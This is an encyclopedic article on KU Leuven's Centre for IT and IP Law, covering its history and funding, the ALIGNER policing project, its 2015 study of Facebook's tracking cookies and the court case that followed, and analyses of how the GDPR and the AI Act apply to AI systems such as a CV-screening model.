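# KU Leuven Centre for IT and IP Law (CiTiP) and EU AI regulation

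## What the centre is, who runs it and who pays for it

The KU Leuven Centre for IT & IP Law (CiTiP) is a research centre of the Faculty of Law and Criminology at KU Leuven in Belgium. Its researchers study how law applies to information technology and to intellectual property, such as copyright and patents. Their subjects include data protection, AI, cybersecurity, media law, health data and liability for damage caused by machines. Much of the law they study comes from the European Union. Besides publishing and teaching, they join large technical research projects as the partner responsible for legal and ethical questions. The centre's profile in the Flemish research register researchportal.be, *KU Leuven Centre for IT & IP Law (CiTiP)*, opens with this role.

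### The law in the background

The EU legislates mainly through regulations and directives. A regulation applies directly in every member state, without national parliaments having to pass anything first. A directive sets a result that each member state must achieve through its own laws, usually by a deadline. A company therefore has to follow a single text under a regulation, but up to 27 national laws, which can differ, under a directive. Regulations still leave some decisions to the member states, such as which authority enforces them.

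Belgium passed a data protection act in 1992 and later adapted it to a 1995 EU directive. In May 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced that directive. Under the GDPR, an organisation that uses personal data needs a legal ground, must tell people what it does with their data, and answers to a national authority that can fine it.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties for AI systems and models according to their risk. It bans a few practices. Among the systems it allows, the strictest requirements apply to high-risk ones, which are classified by their use (ranking job applicants, for example) or by the product they are part of (a medical device, for example). Many duties also depend on a person's or organisation's role. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI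 system under its own authority in a professional capacity. A firm that sells software for ranking applicants is a provider, and an employer that uses the software is a deployer. An employer that has such a tool built and runs it under its own name is both.

Some deployers of high-risk systems, mainly public bodies, must also assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) examines where this duty came from and what a template for the assessment should contain. CiTiP researchers worked on the same problem for police forces in a project described below.

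### From ICRI and CIR to CiTiP

CiTiP grew out of two centres. The first was ICRI, the Interdisciplinary Centre for Law and ICT (the acronym comes from its Dutch name), also in the Leuven law faculty. An early profile, FIDIS's *Katholieke Universiteit Leuven (Belgium)*, describes three teams at ICRI: one for information technology law, one for telecommunications and broadcasting law, and one for legal informatics, which worked on representing legal knowledge in computers and indexing legal texts automatically. The second centre was CIR, the Centre for Intellectual Property Rights. The law faculties of KU Leuven and of UFSAL, a Catholic institution in Brussels, set it up in 1988, according to the French national library's record, BnF's *Centre de recherche en propriété intellectuelle. Belgique*. The two centres ran a master's programme together while they were still separate, as LEFIS's *Advanced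 Master of Intellectual Property Rights* shows.

The centre's founding and anniversary dates are inconsistent. ICRI's founding is usually dated to 1990, but *Conference* (2011) reproduces the programme of its twentieth-anniversary conference, held in November 2011. This suggests that ICRI was founded in 1991 or celebrated a little late. CiTiP celebrated its thirtieth anniversary in October 2019, and LEFIS's announcement, *CiTiP 30th anniversary*, dates the centre's "cornerstones" to 1989. That is a year after CIR began and a year or two before ICRI did, so the thirty years are best read as the approximate age of the whole lineage.

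CiTiP itself is much younger. Its entry on researchportal.be starts on 1 July 2014. The technology lawyer Peggy Valcke became a member on the same day, as did the intellectual property scholars Marie-Christine Janssens and Geertrui Van Overwalle, according to their researchportal.be entries, so the merger seems to have taken administrative effect then. The new name took longer to settle, and a 2015 report on Facebook for the Belgian privacy regulator was still signed ICRI/CIR.

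The centre has roughly tripled in size since 2013, though part of the increase comes from the merger. ICRI's own staff list that year, which *The Interdisciplinary Centre for Law & ICT à Louvain* (2013) copied, left out CIR and had 24 people: two full-time professors, five postdoctoral researchers, fifteen doctoral and legal researchers and two administrators. The latest figure, from imec's *CiTiP*, is over 85 researchers. The figures in between come from undated profiles and don't show a steady rise. MediaFutures' *KU Leuven* gives over 70, while CELTIC-NEXT gives over 80 in a text that seems to be older.

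### Who runs it

Jos Dumortier founded ICRI and was its first director. He worked on data protection, electronic signatures and information security, and also practised law, co-founding the Brussels firm Timelex in 2007. Timelex's notice of a prize he won, *EEMA Presents Lifetime Achievement Award to Jos Dumortier*, credits him and his team with more than 75 European and national research projects. According to his profile in a commercial directory of lawyers, Legal 500's *Jos Dumortier*, he also wrote Belgium's 1992 data protection act at the government's request. If so, he directly influenced Belgian law, but the profile credits him personally, and such profiles are partly advertising. He was a member of CiTiP only from July to September 2014, according to researchportal.be's *Jos Dumortier*.

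Valcke was directing ICRI by November 2011. She is a full professor of law and technology with a long record in media and telecommunications law. Since January 2024 she has sat on the executive board of the Belgian telecoms regulator. IViR's *Prof. P. Valcke* mentions that appointment and still lists her as co-director of CiTiP.

Jan De Bruyne heads the centre, according to the most recent profiles. He is a professor of IT law who first worked on tort law, the rules on when someone must pay for harm done to another. His 2018 doctorate was on the liability of companies that certify other companies' products, and he then moved on to damage caused by AI systems, according to SMU's *Jan DE BRUYNE*. He joined CiTiP in October 2019. researchportal.be's *Jan De Bruyne* lists him as responsible for the centre from 1 January 2024, with no end date. Valcke's title suggests that she still helped run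 the centre after he took over.

Thomas Margoni, a research professor of intellectual property law who specialises in European and comparative copyright, sits on the board of directors and directs the intellectual property and IT law programme, according to JUS's *Thomas Margoni*. Católica Law's *Jozefien Vanherpe* lists Vanherpe, an assistant professor at CiTiP, in what appears to be the same programme post from the academic year 2023–24. Margoni's profile may therefore be a few years old, and he may no longer sit on the board.

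CiTiP is also a research group of imec, a large institute in Leuven for chips and digital technology. The link goes back to ICRI, which helped to found IBBT, a Flemish institute for broadband research. IBBT later became iMinds, which merged with imec. Researchers at the centre can list both affiliations on their papers, and Valcke is a principal investigator at imec. The practical value for the centre is probably contact with imec's many engineers, who set up technical projects that need a legal partner.

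### How an EU project works for a legal partner

A European research project starts when its funder, the European Commission, publishes a call describing what it wants researchers to find out or build. Universities, companies and public bodies form a consortium and write a joint proposal that gives each partner particular tasks. Outside experts score the proposals, and the winners sign a grant agreement that makes each partner responsible for its own part of the work. The partners then owe the Commission periodic progress reports and deliverables, which are reports, tools or events promised by a set date.

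ALIGNER, a project on AI in policing, went through all of this. It ran from October 2021 to September 2024 on €1.5 million, according to BayFOR, an organisation that supports Bavarian researchers in EU programmes. CORDIS, the EU's database of the research it funds, lists the call as *Developing a research roadmap regarding Artificial Intelligence in support of Law Enforcement*. The call was for a roadmap covering where AI would help the police, where it would threaten security, what cybersecurity requirements police AI should meet, and how to stop criminals from misusing the technology.

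Seven partners answered it together, with a German Fraunhofer institute as coordinator. The other full partners were the Basque, Swedish and Munich police, the Swedish Defence Research Agency, the British firm CBRNE Ltd and KU Leuven. Two advisory boards added more than 60 outside experts. KU Leuven's share of the budget was probably modest. An even split would have given each partner about €214,000 for three years, but shares depend on the work each partner takes on, and coordinators tend to get more than the average.

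The project included legal and ethical work throughout. One deliverable on the CORDIS list reviewed the existing law and ethics of AI in policing. Another, "Methods and guidelines for ethical & law assessment", was meant to make that review usable by police forces. One of the project's eight workshops covered the ethics and law of police AI, focusing on the AI Act. For each imagined future use or misuse of AI, the partners identified the relevant technologies and described their risks on short "scenario cards".

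The project's legal work produced the ALIGNER Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment, the last of three assessments that a police force makes of a technology. The force first assesses what the technology can do and how mature it is, then its risks, and then what it could do to people's rights. For the last step, it fills in two complementary templates. Donatella Casaburo, of CiTiP and imec, and Irina Marsh, of CBRNE Ltd, described the method in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2024. Their article is the clearest sign of who did the work, since a deliverable belongs to the whole consortium.

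The partners' final report to the Commission, CORDIS's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap for Policing and Law Enforcement*, calls the tool the first and so far only template of its kind for police AI. It also says the template ensures compliance with Article 27 of the AI Act, which contains the duty Mantelero examines. A template cannot ensure compliance by itself, because compliance depends on how honestly a police force fills it in and what it does with the answers. The report also says that several police agencies and standardisation bodies are taking up the results, but it names none of them, and it was CBRNE Ltd that carried the method into standards work.

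The project's influence on the AI Act itself is more doubtful. In the Commission's CORDIS article *A roadmap for AI technology in law enforcement*, under the heading "Informing the AI Act", the coordinator, Daniel Lückerath, says only that the project drafted recommendations while lawmakers were developing the Act. The roadmap ended with nine policy recommendations and 19 areas for further research, but the article doesn't connect any of them to a change in the Act's text.

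ALIGNER was small compared with AI4Media, a network for AI in the media sector in which KU Leuven also took part. AI4Media had 30 main partners and 35 associate members, according to CORDIS's *AI technology for an ethical and trustworthy European media landscape*. A more recent network, dAIEDGE, works on AI that runs on devices close to the user and has a budget of €10.7 million, according to CORDIS. Lawyers do a small part of the work in projects of that size, and sometimes their job is mostly teaching. For MediaFutures, a programme for start-ups and artists, CiTiP gave webinars and workshops and supplied legal toolkits.

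### What the money makes possible, and what it may steer

The research register researchportal.be listed 91 projects for Peggy Valcke in April 2024 and 94 at a later count. It listed 11 for De Bruyne. These numbers do not add up to a total for the centre, because colleagues share projects and some entries are single doctoral theses. Of the twenty projects at the top of the two lists in early 2024, ten for each professor, nine drew on Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Six drew on the university's own budget and two on its special research fund. The Flemish research council, a Flemish government department and a foreign private sponsor paid for one each. These figures count projects rather than euros, and a Horizon grant usually pays for more than a thesis does.

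The centre could hardly employ so many people without this money. The projects also let lawyers work with police officers and engineers while a system is being designed, when a legal objection can still change it. In ALIGNER, the assessments were meant to help police forces decide whether to buy certain systems at all.

Because the centre relies on project calls, someone else often picks the subject. ALIGNER's promised results follow the call closely, down to a separate deliverable on cybersecurity requirements. The titles in the register suggest the same. De Bruyne's Horizon-funded projects deal with livestock tracking, data on the link between gut and brain, and AI at the edge of networks. The projects funded by the university deal with product liability when an AI system causes damage through a lack of information, and with accuracy as a principle of data processing. The university also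 funds a project on Valcke's list about regulatory sandboxes for AI, which are supervised settings for testing new products. Internal money seems to fund most of the research that starts from a legal problem, while the European projects start from a technology and need the lawyers to make it lawful. Twenty titles are thin evidence, and a researcher can get a good legal article out of a livestock project, but a centre that depends on such calls has less reason to ask whether anyone should build the technology at all.

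Possible industry influence is a separate concern. AI4Media had twelve industrial partners, and KU Leuven organised a policy event for it in June 2024. The event's main message, according to AI4Media (2024), was to enforce the existing AI rules before adding new ones. Companies tend to welcome a delay in new rules, but fewer ask for the existing ones to be enforced. The 2019 anniversary conference showed little sign of deference to industry. According to an attendee's account, the University of Edinburgh's *Three Decades @ the Crossroads of IP, ICT and Law conference*, speakers and audience gave Google's representative a hard time over copyright, and the keynote speaker Karen Yeung attacked the idea that regulation stifles innovation.

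As a safeguard, ICRI promised in 2013 to conduct research "in a spirit of academic freedom and freedom of inquiry". In the same text, it offered advice and consultancy to legislators, public bodies and private enterprises, but set no rule for keeping research and consultancy separate. The register gives outsiders more to check because it lists a funder for every project. It still has gaps, such as Valcke's project on monitoring media pluralism, whose funder is listed as "Foreign private sponsor - undefined".

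## Investigating Facebook and applying data protection law to AI

In November 2014 Facebook announced new terms of service and policies on data and cookies, which took effect on 30 January 2015. According to Lexgo's *Belgian research report claims Facebook tracks the internet use of everyone*, Belgium's state secretary for privacy, Bart Tommelein, urged the Privacy Commission, then the national data protection regulator, to look into the changes. The Commission asked CiTiP, then called ICRI/CIR, and two partner groups for a study.

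### How the researchers worked

In *From social media service to advertising network*, Van Alsenoy, Verdoodt and colleagues (2015) compared Facebook's new terms with the 2013 versions and with European law. The lawyers came from ICRI/CIR, the media researchers from SMIT at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and the computer scientists from COSIC, KU Leuven's computer security and cryptography group. Valcke and Janssens were among the seven academics who supervised them. The six authors signed all ten chapters jointly, so who wrote what is partly guesswork. The chapters on consent and contract terms look like the lawyers' work, and the SMIT researchers probably contributed most on Facebook's advertising tools.

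The credits for the technical annex, *Facebook Tracking Through Social Plug-ins* (Acar, Van Alsenoy and colleagues, 2015), are clearer. They list three COSIC researchers, one researcher from DistriNet (another Leuven computer science group) and one lawyer, Brendan Van Alsenoy, who was also first author of the main report.

The team had an internal draft ready on the day the terms took effect. It could work this fast because it built on two earlier projects, EMSOC and SPION, which the Flemish innovation agency had funded. The team published a draft on 23 February 2015 and revised it in March and August, still labelling the August version a draft.

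The legal part tested Facebook's terms against three directives. Under the 1995 data protection directive, consent had to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Article 5(3) of the e-Privacy Directive requires consent before anyone stores or reads information on a person's device, unless doing so is necessary to transmit a communication or provide a service the person explicitly requested. The Unfair Contract Terms Directive protects consumers against one-sided clauses.

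The technical part looked at cookies and social plug-ins. A cookie is a small piece of text that a website stores in a browser and gets back on later visits. A plug-in such as the Like button loads from Facebook's servers, so a browser that opens a page with the button also sends Facebook the page's address and any Facebook cookies it holds. For each scenario, the researchers started a clean virtual machine (a simulated computer with no browsing history), browsed by hand, and recorded and decrypted the traffic. The machine shared its internet address with thousands of others at the university, so Facebook could not have recognised it by its address alone.

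### What they found, and Facebook's reply

Facebook could justify its basic service as necessary for its contract with users, but it generally needed their consent for advertising. Van Alsenoy and colleagues called that consent "highly questionable" overall. People could hardly refuse a dominant network that "everyone is on", and they had to accept commercial profiling along with the basic features. Purposes such as "Provide, Improve and Develop Services" were also too vague to count as specific. The researchers were firmer about targeted advertising, where they found that Facebook's opt-out did not meet the legal requirements because it treated silence as agreement.

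The user controls had gaps as well. Facebook could turn a user's "like" into an advertisement, a Sponsored Story, and users could avoid this only by no longer liking things. To keep the mobile app from reading their location, they had to change the phone's own settings. The report also examined the clauses on liability, one-sided changes, choice of court and termination, among others, and concluded that several terms broke the Unfair Contract Terms Directive. These violations already existed in 2013. A 2015 post on the blog Inforrm by co-authors of the report described the 2015 terms as mostly a repackaging of old practices.

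The evidence on tracking was the strongest. Facebook set a cookie named "datr" in the browser of anyone who opened a page on facebook.com, with or without an account. The cookie held a unique browser identifier and lasted two years. In one test, Acar and colleagues searched Google for Facebook's data policy, opened the policy, and then visited a Belgian page about prostate cancer treatment. The page had a Like button, so Facebook received the cookie and the page's address even though nobody had clicked it.

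The browser of a logged-in user sent Facebook 11 cookies. After the user logged out, it still sent four, including datr and one with an encrypted version of the user's Facebook ID, and deactivating the account did not remove them. For people who had never opened a Facebook page, none of the more than 25 test pages with plug-ins set a cookie, but a few real sites, such as mtv.com and okcupid.com, did cause Facebook to set one. Of the 100 sites that Belgians visited most, 95 loaded properly, and the researchers listed 34 sites with Facebook plug-ins, including kuleuven.be.

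Facebook sent Europeans who didn't want targeted advertising to an industry website to opt out. The researchers found that when someone checked their status there using a browser without any Facebook cookies, Facebook placed the datr cookie, and opting out did not remove it. The American and Canadian equivalents of the site set no identifying cookie. The researchers said they "have no idea" why, according to Vice's *Researchers Claim Facebook Tracks You Even If You Opt Out*. Facebook replied that it recognised a user's opt-out and applied it across all browsers and devices, which may have been true of the advertisements but didn't explain why it set the cookie.

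Facebook's main defence was that datr protected its service, for example against fake accounts and attacks. The annex could not disprove this because it measured what data Facebook received, not how Facebook used them. In a 2011 audit, the Irish regulator had also raised no concern about the cookie, provided that Facebook kept data from plug-ins only briefly and did not use them for profiling. Van Alsenoy and colleagues answered that the legal exemption for security cookies covers only a service the person has requested, and that someone without an account who reads a page about cancer has requested nothing from Facebook. They argued that tracking non-users therefore broke Article 5(3) even if Facebook never used the data for advertising. This is the better argument because it doesn't depend on Facebook's intentions.

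Facebook also denied that Belgium had authority over it, accepting only Irish law and the Irish regulator. In its announcement *On 13 May the Belgian Authority adopted a first recommendation of principle* (2015), the Belgian regulator added that Facebook contested the findings without offering facts against them, but admitted that the researchers had uncovered "bugs". The regulator was Facebook's opponent and published this account less than a month before the two met in court.

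### Six years in court

On 13 May 2015 the Privacy Commission recommended that Facebook get opt-in consent before using plug-in data for advertising, and that it stop systematically placing long-term identifying cookies on non-users' devices. The recommendation was not binding and the Commission could not issue fines, so it went to court.

On 10 June 2015 it summoned three Facebook companies in urgent proceedings before the Dutch-speaking Court of First Instance in Brussels. This case covered only non-users and mainly the datr cookie. On 9 November the court ordered Facebook to stop the disputed use of the cookie, with a penalty of €250,000 a day if it failed to comply. Facebook obeyed by blocking its Belgian site for people without an account. It said this was the only way to comply without risking users' safety, as Silicon UK's *Belgian Appeal Strikes Down Facebook Privacy Ruling* reported.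 The appeal court annulled the order on 29 June 2016 because it found that it had no jurisdiction and that the matter was not urgent, according to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Belgian Authority publishes new recommendation* (2017).

Meanwhile, the Commission had started a full case on 15 January 2016, covering both users and non-users. It won on 16 February 2018, and Facebook appealed. On 25 May, the GDPR began to apply and the Commission became the Data Protection Authority. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", when a company operates across borders, the regulator in the country of its main establishment takes the lead. Facebook's main establishment was in Ireland, so it argued that the Belgian regulator could no longer sue.

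On 8 May 2019 the appeal court referred this question to the EU Court of Justice. It also held that Belgian courts had no jurisdiction over Facebook Ireland or the American parent company, as GAVC Law's *Brussels Court of Appeal rejects jurisdiction against Facebook Inc* (2019) noted. This left only the Belgian subsidiary in the case. Neither the regulator's press release nor the timeline in the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Facebook case* (2021) explicitly mentions this defeat.

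On 15 June 2021, the Court of Justice ruled in Case C-645/19 that a regulator other than the lead regulator may bring a cross-border case before its national courts, but only in the situations that the GDPR provides for. The company need not have an establishment in that regulator's country. A case about events before the GDPR could also continue if it met the other conditions. The judges left it to the court in Brussels to decide whether Facebook had tracked anyone unlawfully. The case was still running in 2022, and it is unclear whether the appeal court has ever ruled on the tracking itself.

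### How much of this came from the report

The investigation would probably have gone ahead without the report. Tommelein had asked for an investigation, and the Belgian, Dutch and Hamburg regulators had been working together since January 2015, before the report's first public draft. The Commission based its claim that Belgian law applied on Facebook's office in Brussels and an earlier Court of Justice judgment about Google. The rulings of 2016, 2019 and 2021 were mostly about jurisdiction, which the measurements could not help settle.

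The report influenced which practices the Commission challenged. The Commission publicly credited the study and said that it had concentrated on the eighth chapter, about plug-ins. It advised website owners to use Social Share Privacy, a tool described in the report that keeps a plug-in inactive until the visitor clicks on it. Its first court case dealt with non-users and the datr cookie, where the report had found a clear violation. The Commission could have learned about the cookie from the Irish audit, but not that the European opt-out site was setting it in March 2015.

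The other chapters had less influence. In its *Recommandation n° 04/2015* (2015), the Belgian Privacy Commission promised a second recommendation on the remaining problems later that year. The next one seems to have come in April 2017 and again covered cookies and plug-ins, along with tracking pixels. The analysis of unfair contract terms apparently led to no action in Belgium.

Facebook did change its practice. Dimova, Franken and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking the Evolution of Cookie-based Tracking on Facebook*, compared four sets of measurements that researchers had made for the Belgian case between 2015 and 2022. In 2015 a non-user received the datr cookie just by opening Facebook's site. By 2018 the visitor had to interact with the page first, and by 2022 to accept at least "essential" cookies in a banner. But datr counted as essential, and Facebook still received it from other websites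 once a visitor had accepted it. Dimova and colleagues link the improvement to regulation generally, including the GDPR. One change is more closely connected to action by the French regulator, which fined Facebook €60 million in January 2022 for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. By March the banner had a button for refusing the optional ones. The closest Belgian equivalent is that Facebook withdrew datr after the 2015 order, but only until the appeal.

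### A CV-screening model under the GDPR

The Facebook researchers had to ask who was responsible for the data and whether the people concerned had agreed to each use. Companies that train AI systems on personal data face the same questions. Dewitte (2025) sets out the answers in *AI Meets the GDPR*, an introductory chapter in a handbook edited by his KU Leuven colleague Nathalie Smuha. His examples include tax fraud and bank loans. The same steps can be applied to a CV-screening model. Suppose a software firm trains one on an employer's old job applications, labelled to show who was hired, and sells it to other employers to rank their applicants.

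The GDPR applies if the data relate to someone whom the firm or anyone else could identify by means they are reasonably likely to use. Deleting the names from the CVs is rarely enough, because a career history can be unique. The firm could replace exact ages with ranges, or add small errors, but a CV that can no longer be linked to anyone may be of little use for training the model. The trained model can count as personal data too, since an attacker can sometimes work out from its behaviour whether a certain person's data was in the training set. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, took a similar view in December 2024, holding that such a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant.

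Dewitte treats records in which codes replace names as personal data. After he wrote, the Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, September 2025) that such records are not personal data for every recipient. Their status depends on whether the recipient could realistically identify the people. An employer that sends coded CVs to a software firm and keeps the key still holds personal data. The firm may not be holding personal data, though a detailed CV could identify the applicant without the key.

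Most duties fall on the controller, whoever decides why and how to use the data. Dewitte assigns this role separately for each phase. If the employer supplies its old CVs in return for free use of the model, it and the firm are probably joint controllers of the training. An employer that later buys the model is the controller when it ranks its own applicants. If the firm runs the ranking on its servers for that employer, the firm is only a processor, which acts on instructions. It becomes a controller if it keeps the new CVs to improve its product. Dewitte worries that the Court of Justice has stretched joint control so far that everyone in a chain like this could be responsible. For example, he cites the court's decision that Fashion ID, an online clothes shop, was jointly responsible with Facebook for the data collected by the Like button on its site.

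Each use then needs one of six legal grounds. Consent is a weak ground here because a job applicant cannot freely refuse. The firm and the employers would more likely rely on their legitimate interests, but they would have to show that no less intrusive method would work.

Purpose limitation is a bigger obstacle. The applicants sent their CVs to get a job, and few would expect them to be used to train a commercial product. Dewitte writes that a use incompatible with the original purpose needs a new legal ground. The GDPR is arguably stricter, since Article 6(4) mentions only consent or a specific law as exceptions to the compatibility test, which would stop the firm from switching to legitimate interests. Scraping CVs from public profiles would also be risky. Four regulators fined Clearview AI, which had built a facial recognition system from photographs on the internet, and rejected the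 idea that public images are free for any use.

Data minimisation means that a firm should decide what an AI model is for before it collects any data, and leave out details that add little, such as photographs and hobbies. Collecting less data can make discrimination harder to detect, and the AI Act has a separate rule on using sensitive data to look for bias.

Dewitte says little about accuracy. A low score is harder to challenge than a wrong employment date because the score is a prediction, although opinions and assessments about a person are also personal data. Wrong scores can do serious harm. The Dutch tax administration's erroneous risk profiles cut thousands of people off from social protection, and the Dutch regulator fined the administration.

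The last step is the decision about the applicant. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, and the GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example. An employer may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law allows them or the applicant explicitly consents. Dewitte stresses that an employer can't avoid the rule by adding a recruiter who approves every ranking without any real influence over it. In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21) of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency was itself making an automated decision when it calculated a score that a lender relied on heavily. The rule might therefore also apply to a software firm that sells scores for applicants.

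Dewitte left open whether people have a right to an explanation of an individual decision, which scholars had disputed for years. Three weeks after his chapter appeared, the Court of Justice largely settled the matter in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case about a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract because of her credit score. The company has to explain, in terms she can understand, how it actually used her data to reach the result, and giving her the formula is not enough. An applicant whom the model rejects automatically could therefore ask the employer which parts of the CV counted and how.

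## Interpreting, testing and explaining the AI Act

A firm that sells a CV-screening model must comply with the AI Act as well as the GDPR. The Act treats the model as a product, and the firm must check it for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights before selling it. CiTiP researchers criticised the Act's wording when it was a draft and now explain the adopted text to the organisations that must follow it.

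### The risk classes

Lawyers often picture the Act as a four-tier pyramid, as Lexgo's *The AI Act's transparency obligations* does. The top tier is banned practices, such as harmful manipulation by subliminal techniques. The second tier is high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it belongs to a product that already needs an outside safety check under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or if its use is listed in Annex III. The Annex III uses include recruitment (which covers the CV-screening model), education, access to public benefits, policing and the courts.

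The third tier covers systems that could mislead people about what they are seeing or talking to, such as chatbots and deepfake generators. Article 50 imposes transparency duties on their providers or deployers. Most other systems are minimal-risk and face few duties. The tiers overlap, so a chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk and also falls under Article 50. General-purpose models, such as the language models behind most chatbots, have their own rules outside these tiers.

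In *The EU AI Act* (2022), CiTiP researcher Katerina Yordanova set out what the draft Act required of providers of high-risk AI systems. The provider designs the system, assesses its impact internally, and then puts it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider registers a stand-alone system in an EU database, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. If the system changes substantially, the provider must repeat the process from the conformity assessment onwards. The adopted Act keeps this basic procedure.

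### Interpreting the text

Peggy Valcke co-edited *The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act: A Commentary* (2024) with Ceyhun Necati Pehlivan and Nikolaus Forgó. A commentary goes through a law article by article and explains what each provision means, where it came from and how it fits with other laws. Commentaries are not legally binding, but lawyers and judges in continental Europe use them heavily, especially when a law is too new to have produced many judgments. This one was published in the year the Act was adopted and predates the 2026 amendments.

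Yordanova's article examines the effects of the draft AI Act's definition of a provider, which included people and organisations that supplied their systems free of charge. She read this as covering both Microsoft and an individual developer of free software. She found it unclear whether uploading a program to GitHub, a site for sharing code, would count as placing it on the market.

Her reading was probably too broad. The draft defined making a system available on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, which leaves out most hobbyists. But its definition of putting a system into service didn't require commercial activity, so her worry was justified for developers who gave a tool directly to its first user. The adopted Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, banned or covered by Article 50. A volunteer who publishes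 a free program for ranking CVs can't rely on that exemption and would have to argue that the activity wasn't commercial.

Two of her other criticisms still apply to the adopted text. It defines emotion recognition as inferring people's "emotions or intentions", although intention has a different and much more technical meaning in criminal law. Its definition of biometric data also leaves out the GDPR's condition that the data allow or confirm someone's unique identification. The preamble's instruction to interpret the term in the light of the GDPR only partly resolves this difference.

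### Can product-safety law protect fundamental rights?

In *The European Union's AI Act*, Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung doubt that the law will protect people effectively, because it leaves crucial decisions to providers without adequate oversight or redress. Smuha is a legal scholar at KU Leuven, and Yeung was the keynote speaker at CiTiP's 2019 conference.

The CV-screening model shows why this is a serious objection. Engineers can agree on how hot a kettle's handle may get, but whether a ranking disadvantages older women more than an employer can justify is a legal and moral judgment. Under the Act, the provider makes that judgment first, when it decides which remaining risks are acceptable. For most uses in Annex III, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment itself, without needing an outside body's approval. An applicant who suspects discrimination can complain to the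 market surveillance authority and, in some cases, ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision, but the Act doesn't entitle the applicant to compensation.

The best argument for the Act's design is that it applies before anyone is harmed. Discrimination law usually depends on a victim who notices something and can afford to sue, and a rejected applicant rarely sees how the other candidates scored. The Act requires the provider to test the system and keep records that an authority can demand. It also leaves the GDPR and discrimination law in force, so it doesn't have to protect rights on its own. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) adds that the Act extends product-safety rules to fundamental rights and so creates a framework in which regulators and companies can learn how to assess risks to those rights.

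On balance, the critics are right that the Act gives affected people few new remedies, but it does produce evidence that would otherwise not exist, as its defenders argue. The value of that evidence depends on whether the authorities have the staff to request and understand it. They have hardly begun to do so, since the high-risk rules don't yet apply.

### Trying out the rules

Policy prototyping tests whether a legal rule is clear and workable by having people carry it out, often before it applies. Thomas Gils, a research associate at CiTiP, is responsible for this work at the Knowledge Centre Data & Society, according to the International Institute of Communications' *Thomas Gils*. The Knowledge Centre was set up under the Flemish action plan on AI. The OECD's *Knowledge Centre for Data and Society* (2025) describes it as a combination of three research centres: CiTiP, MICT at Ghent University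 and SMIT in Brussels, which also worked on the Facebook report. CiTiP therefore shares credit for the Knowledge Centre's publications.

In *From Policy to Practice*, Gils and colleagues applied the method to the draft Act's transparency requirements by having participants write the required documents, such as the instructions for use that come with a high-risk system. This can expose problems that a lawyer reading the text would miss. For example, a provider has to state how accurate its system is, but it only becomes obvious that a single percentage gives a recruiter very little information when someone tries to write the statement.

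Meta used the method on a larger scale. *Testing the EU's AI Act's Effectiveness With the Open Loop Initiative* (Andrade and Zarra, 2023) reports that more than 50 European AI companies tested key requirements of the draft, which led to six recommendations for making it clearer, more feasible and more effective. Andrade and Zarra worked for Meta, which the Act would regulate. The Knowledge Centre has no such stake, but it also depends on volunteers, who are probably more conscientious than the average company and face no fine for mistakes. Prototyping also can't resolve Smuha and Yeung's objection, because a rule that companies find clear and easy to follow may still do little for the people it is meant to protect.

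The Knowledge Centre Data & Society's 2026 exercise deals with Article 25(4). This provision requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers of tools and components, so that it gets the information and technical access it needs to comply. The Centre reopened its call for participants to find AI providers, their suppliers and lawyers who had drafted IT contracts. The text of the Act is now settled, so the exercise is more likely to influence contracts than legislation. That could still help small firms, which have little power on their own to demand information from large suppliers.

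### What a sandbox can and cannot do

According to Yordanova's *AI Sandboxes*, Britain's financial regulator popularised regulatory sandboxes, or supervised test settings, about a decade ago, and within five years more than 70 were running in over 50 jurisdictions. Yordanova is writing her doctorate on AI sandboxes, and this is probably the university-funded project on Valcke's list.

In an explainer from the Knowledge Centre Data & Society (2021), Yordanova stressed that a sandbox doesn't give a company immunity. If the company accidentally breaks a rule, the regulator will usually give it time to fix the mistake, but the company still has to pay for any damage. A national regulator also can't waive EU requirements, which is a severe limit because most of the rules that matter to an AI company in Europe are EU rules. British and Singaporean regulators have more freedom, so Yordanova expects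 their sandboxes to be more attractive.

The AI Act contains one exception, Article 59, which lets participants reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. They may do so only to develop systems that serve a substantial public interest in one of five areas, and under strict conditions on necessity, monitoring and record-keeping. Recruitment isn't one of those areas, so the exception wouldn't help the CV-screening firm with its purpose limitation problem.

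In 2023 the European Parliament wanted to reward providers more by presuming that a high-risk system complied with the Act if it met the requirements on leaving the sandbox. Yordanova argued against this in Librestories' *Regulatory Sandboxes for AI*. Developers update software constantly, so the presumption might soon rest on a version no longer in use, and a test in a controlled environment is weak evidence of how the system behaves outside it. Companies can also cheat, as Volkswagen did in emissions tests, and a presumption could then hide the violation. If there had to be a presumption, she wanted it to expire, for example after six months or a year.

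The adopted Act has no such presumption. Providers instead receive a report that authorities must take "positively into account", which is much weaker. Yordanova argued for this outcome, but there is no evidence that the negotiators acted on her argument.

She thinks sandboxes are useful because they let regulators see new technology early and can help companies bring products to market more safely. But she objects to using them mainly for compliance, because each one takes few participants and needs several regulators, which makes it expensive. A cheaper advice desk could answer most legal questions. Cross-border sandboxes would be even harder, since even financial regulators, who have the most experience, have had little success with them.

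An article by Nathan Genicot and Thiago Guimaraes Moraes, as summarised by their research group LSTS at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, distinguishes sandboxes from the Act's separate rules on testing in real-world conditions. Sandboxes centre on legal guidance, while real-world testing removes regulatory barriers. Some of the flexibility that Yordanova finds lacking in the sandboxes is therefore available elsewhere in the Act.

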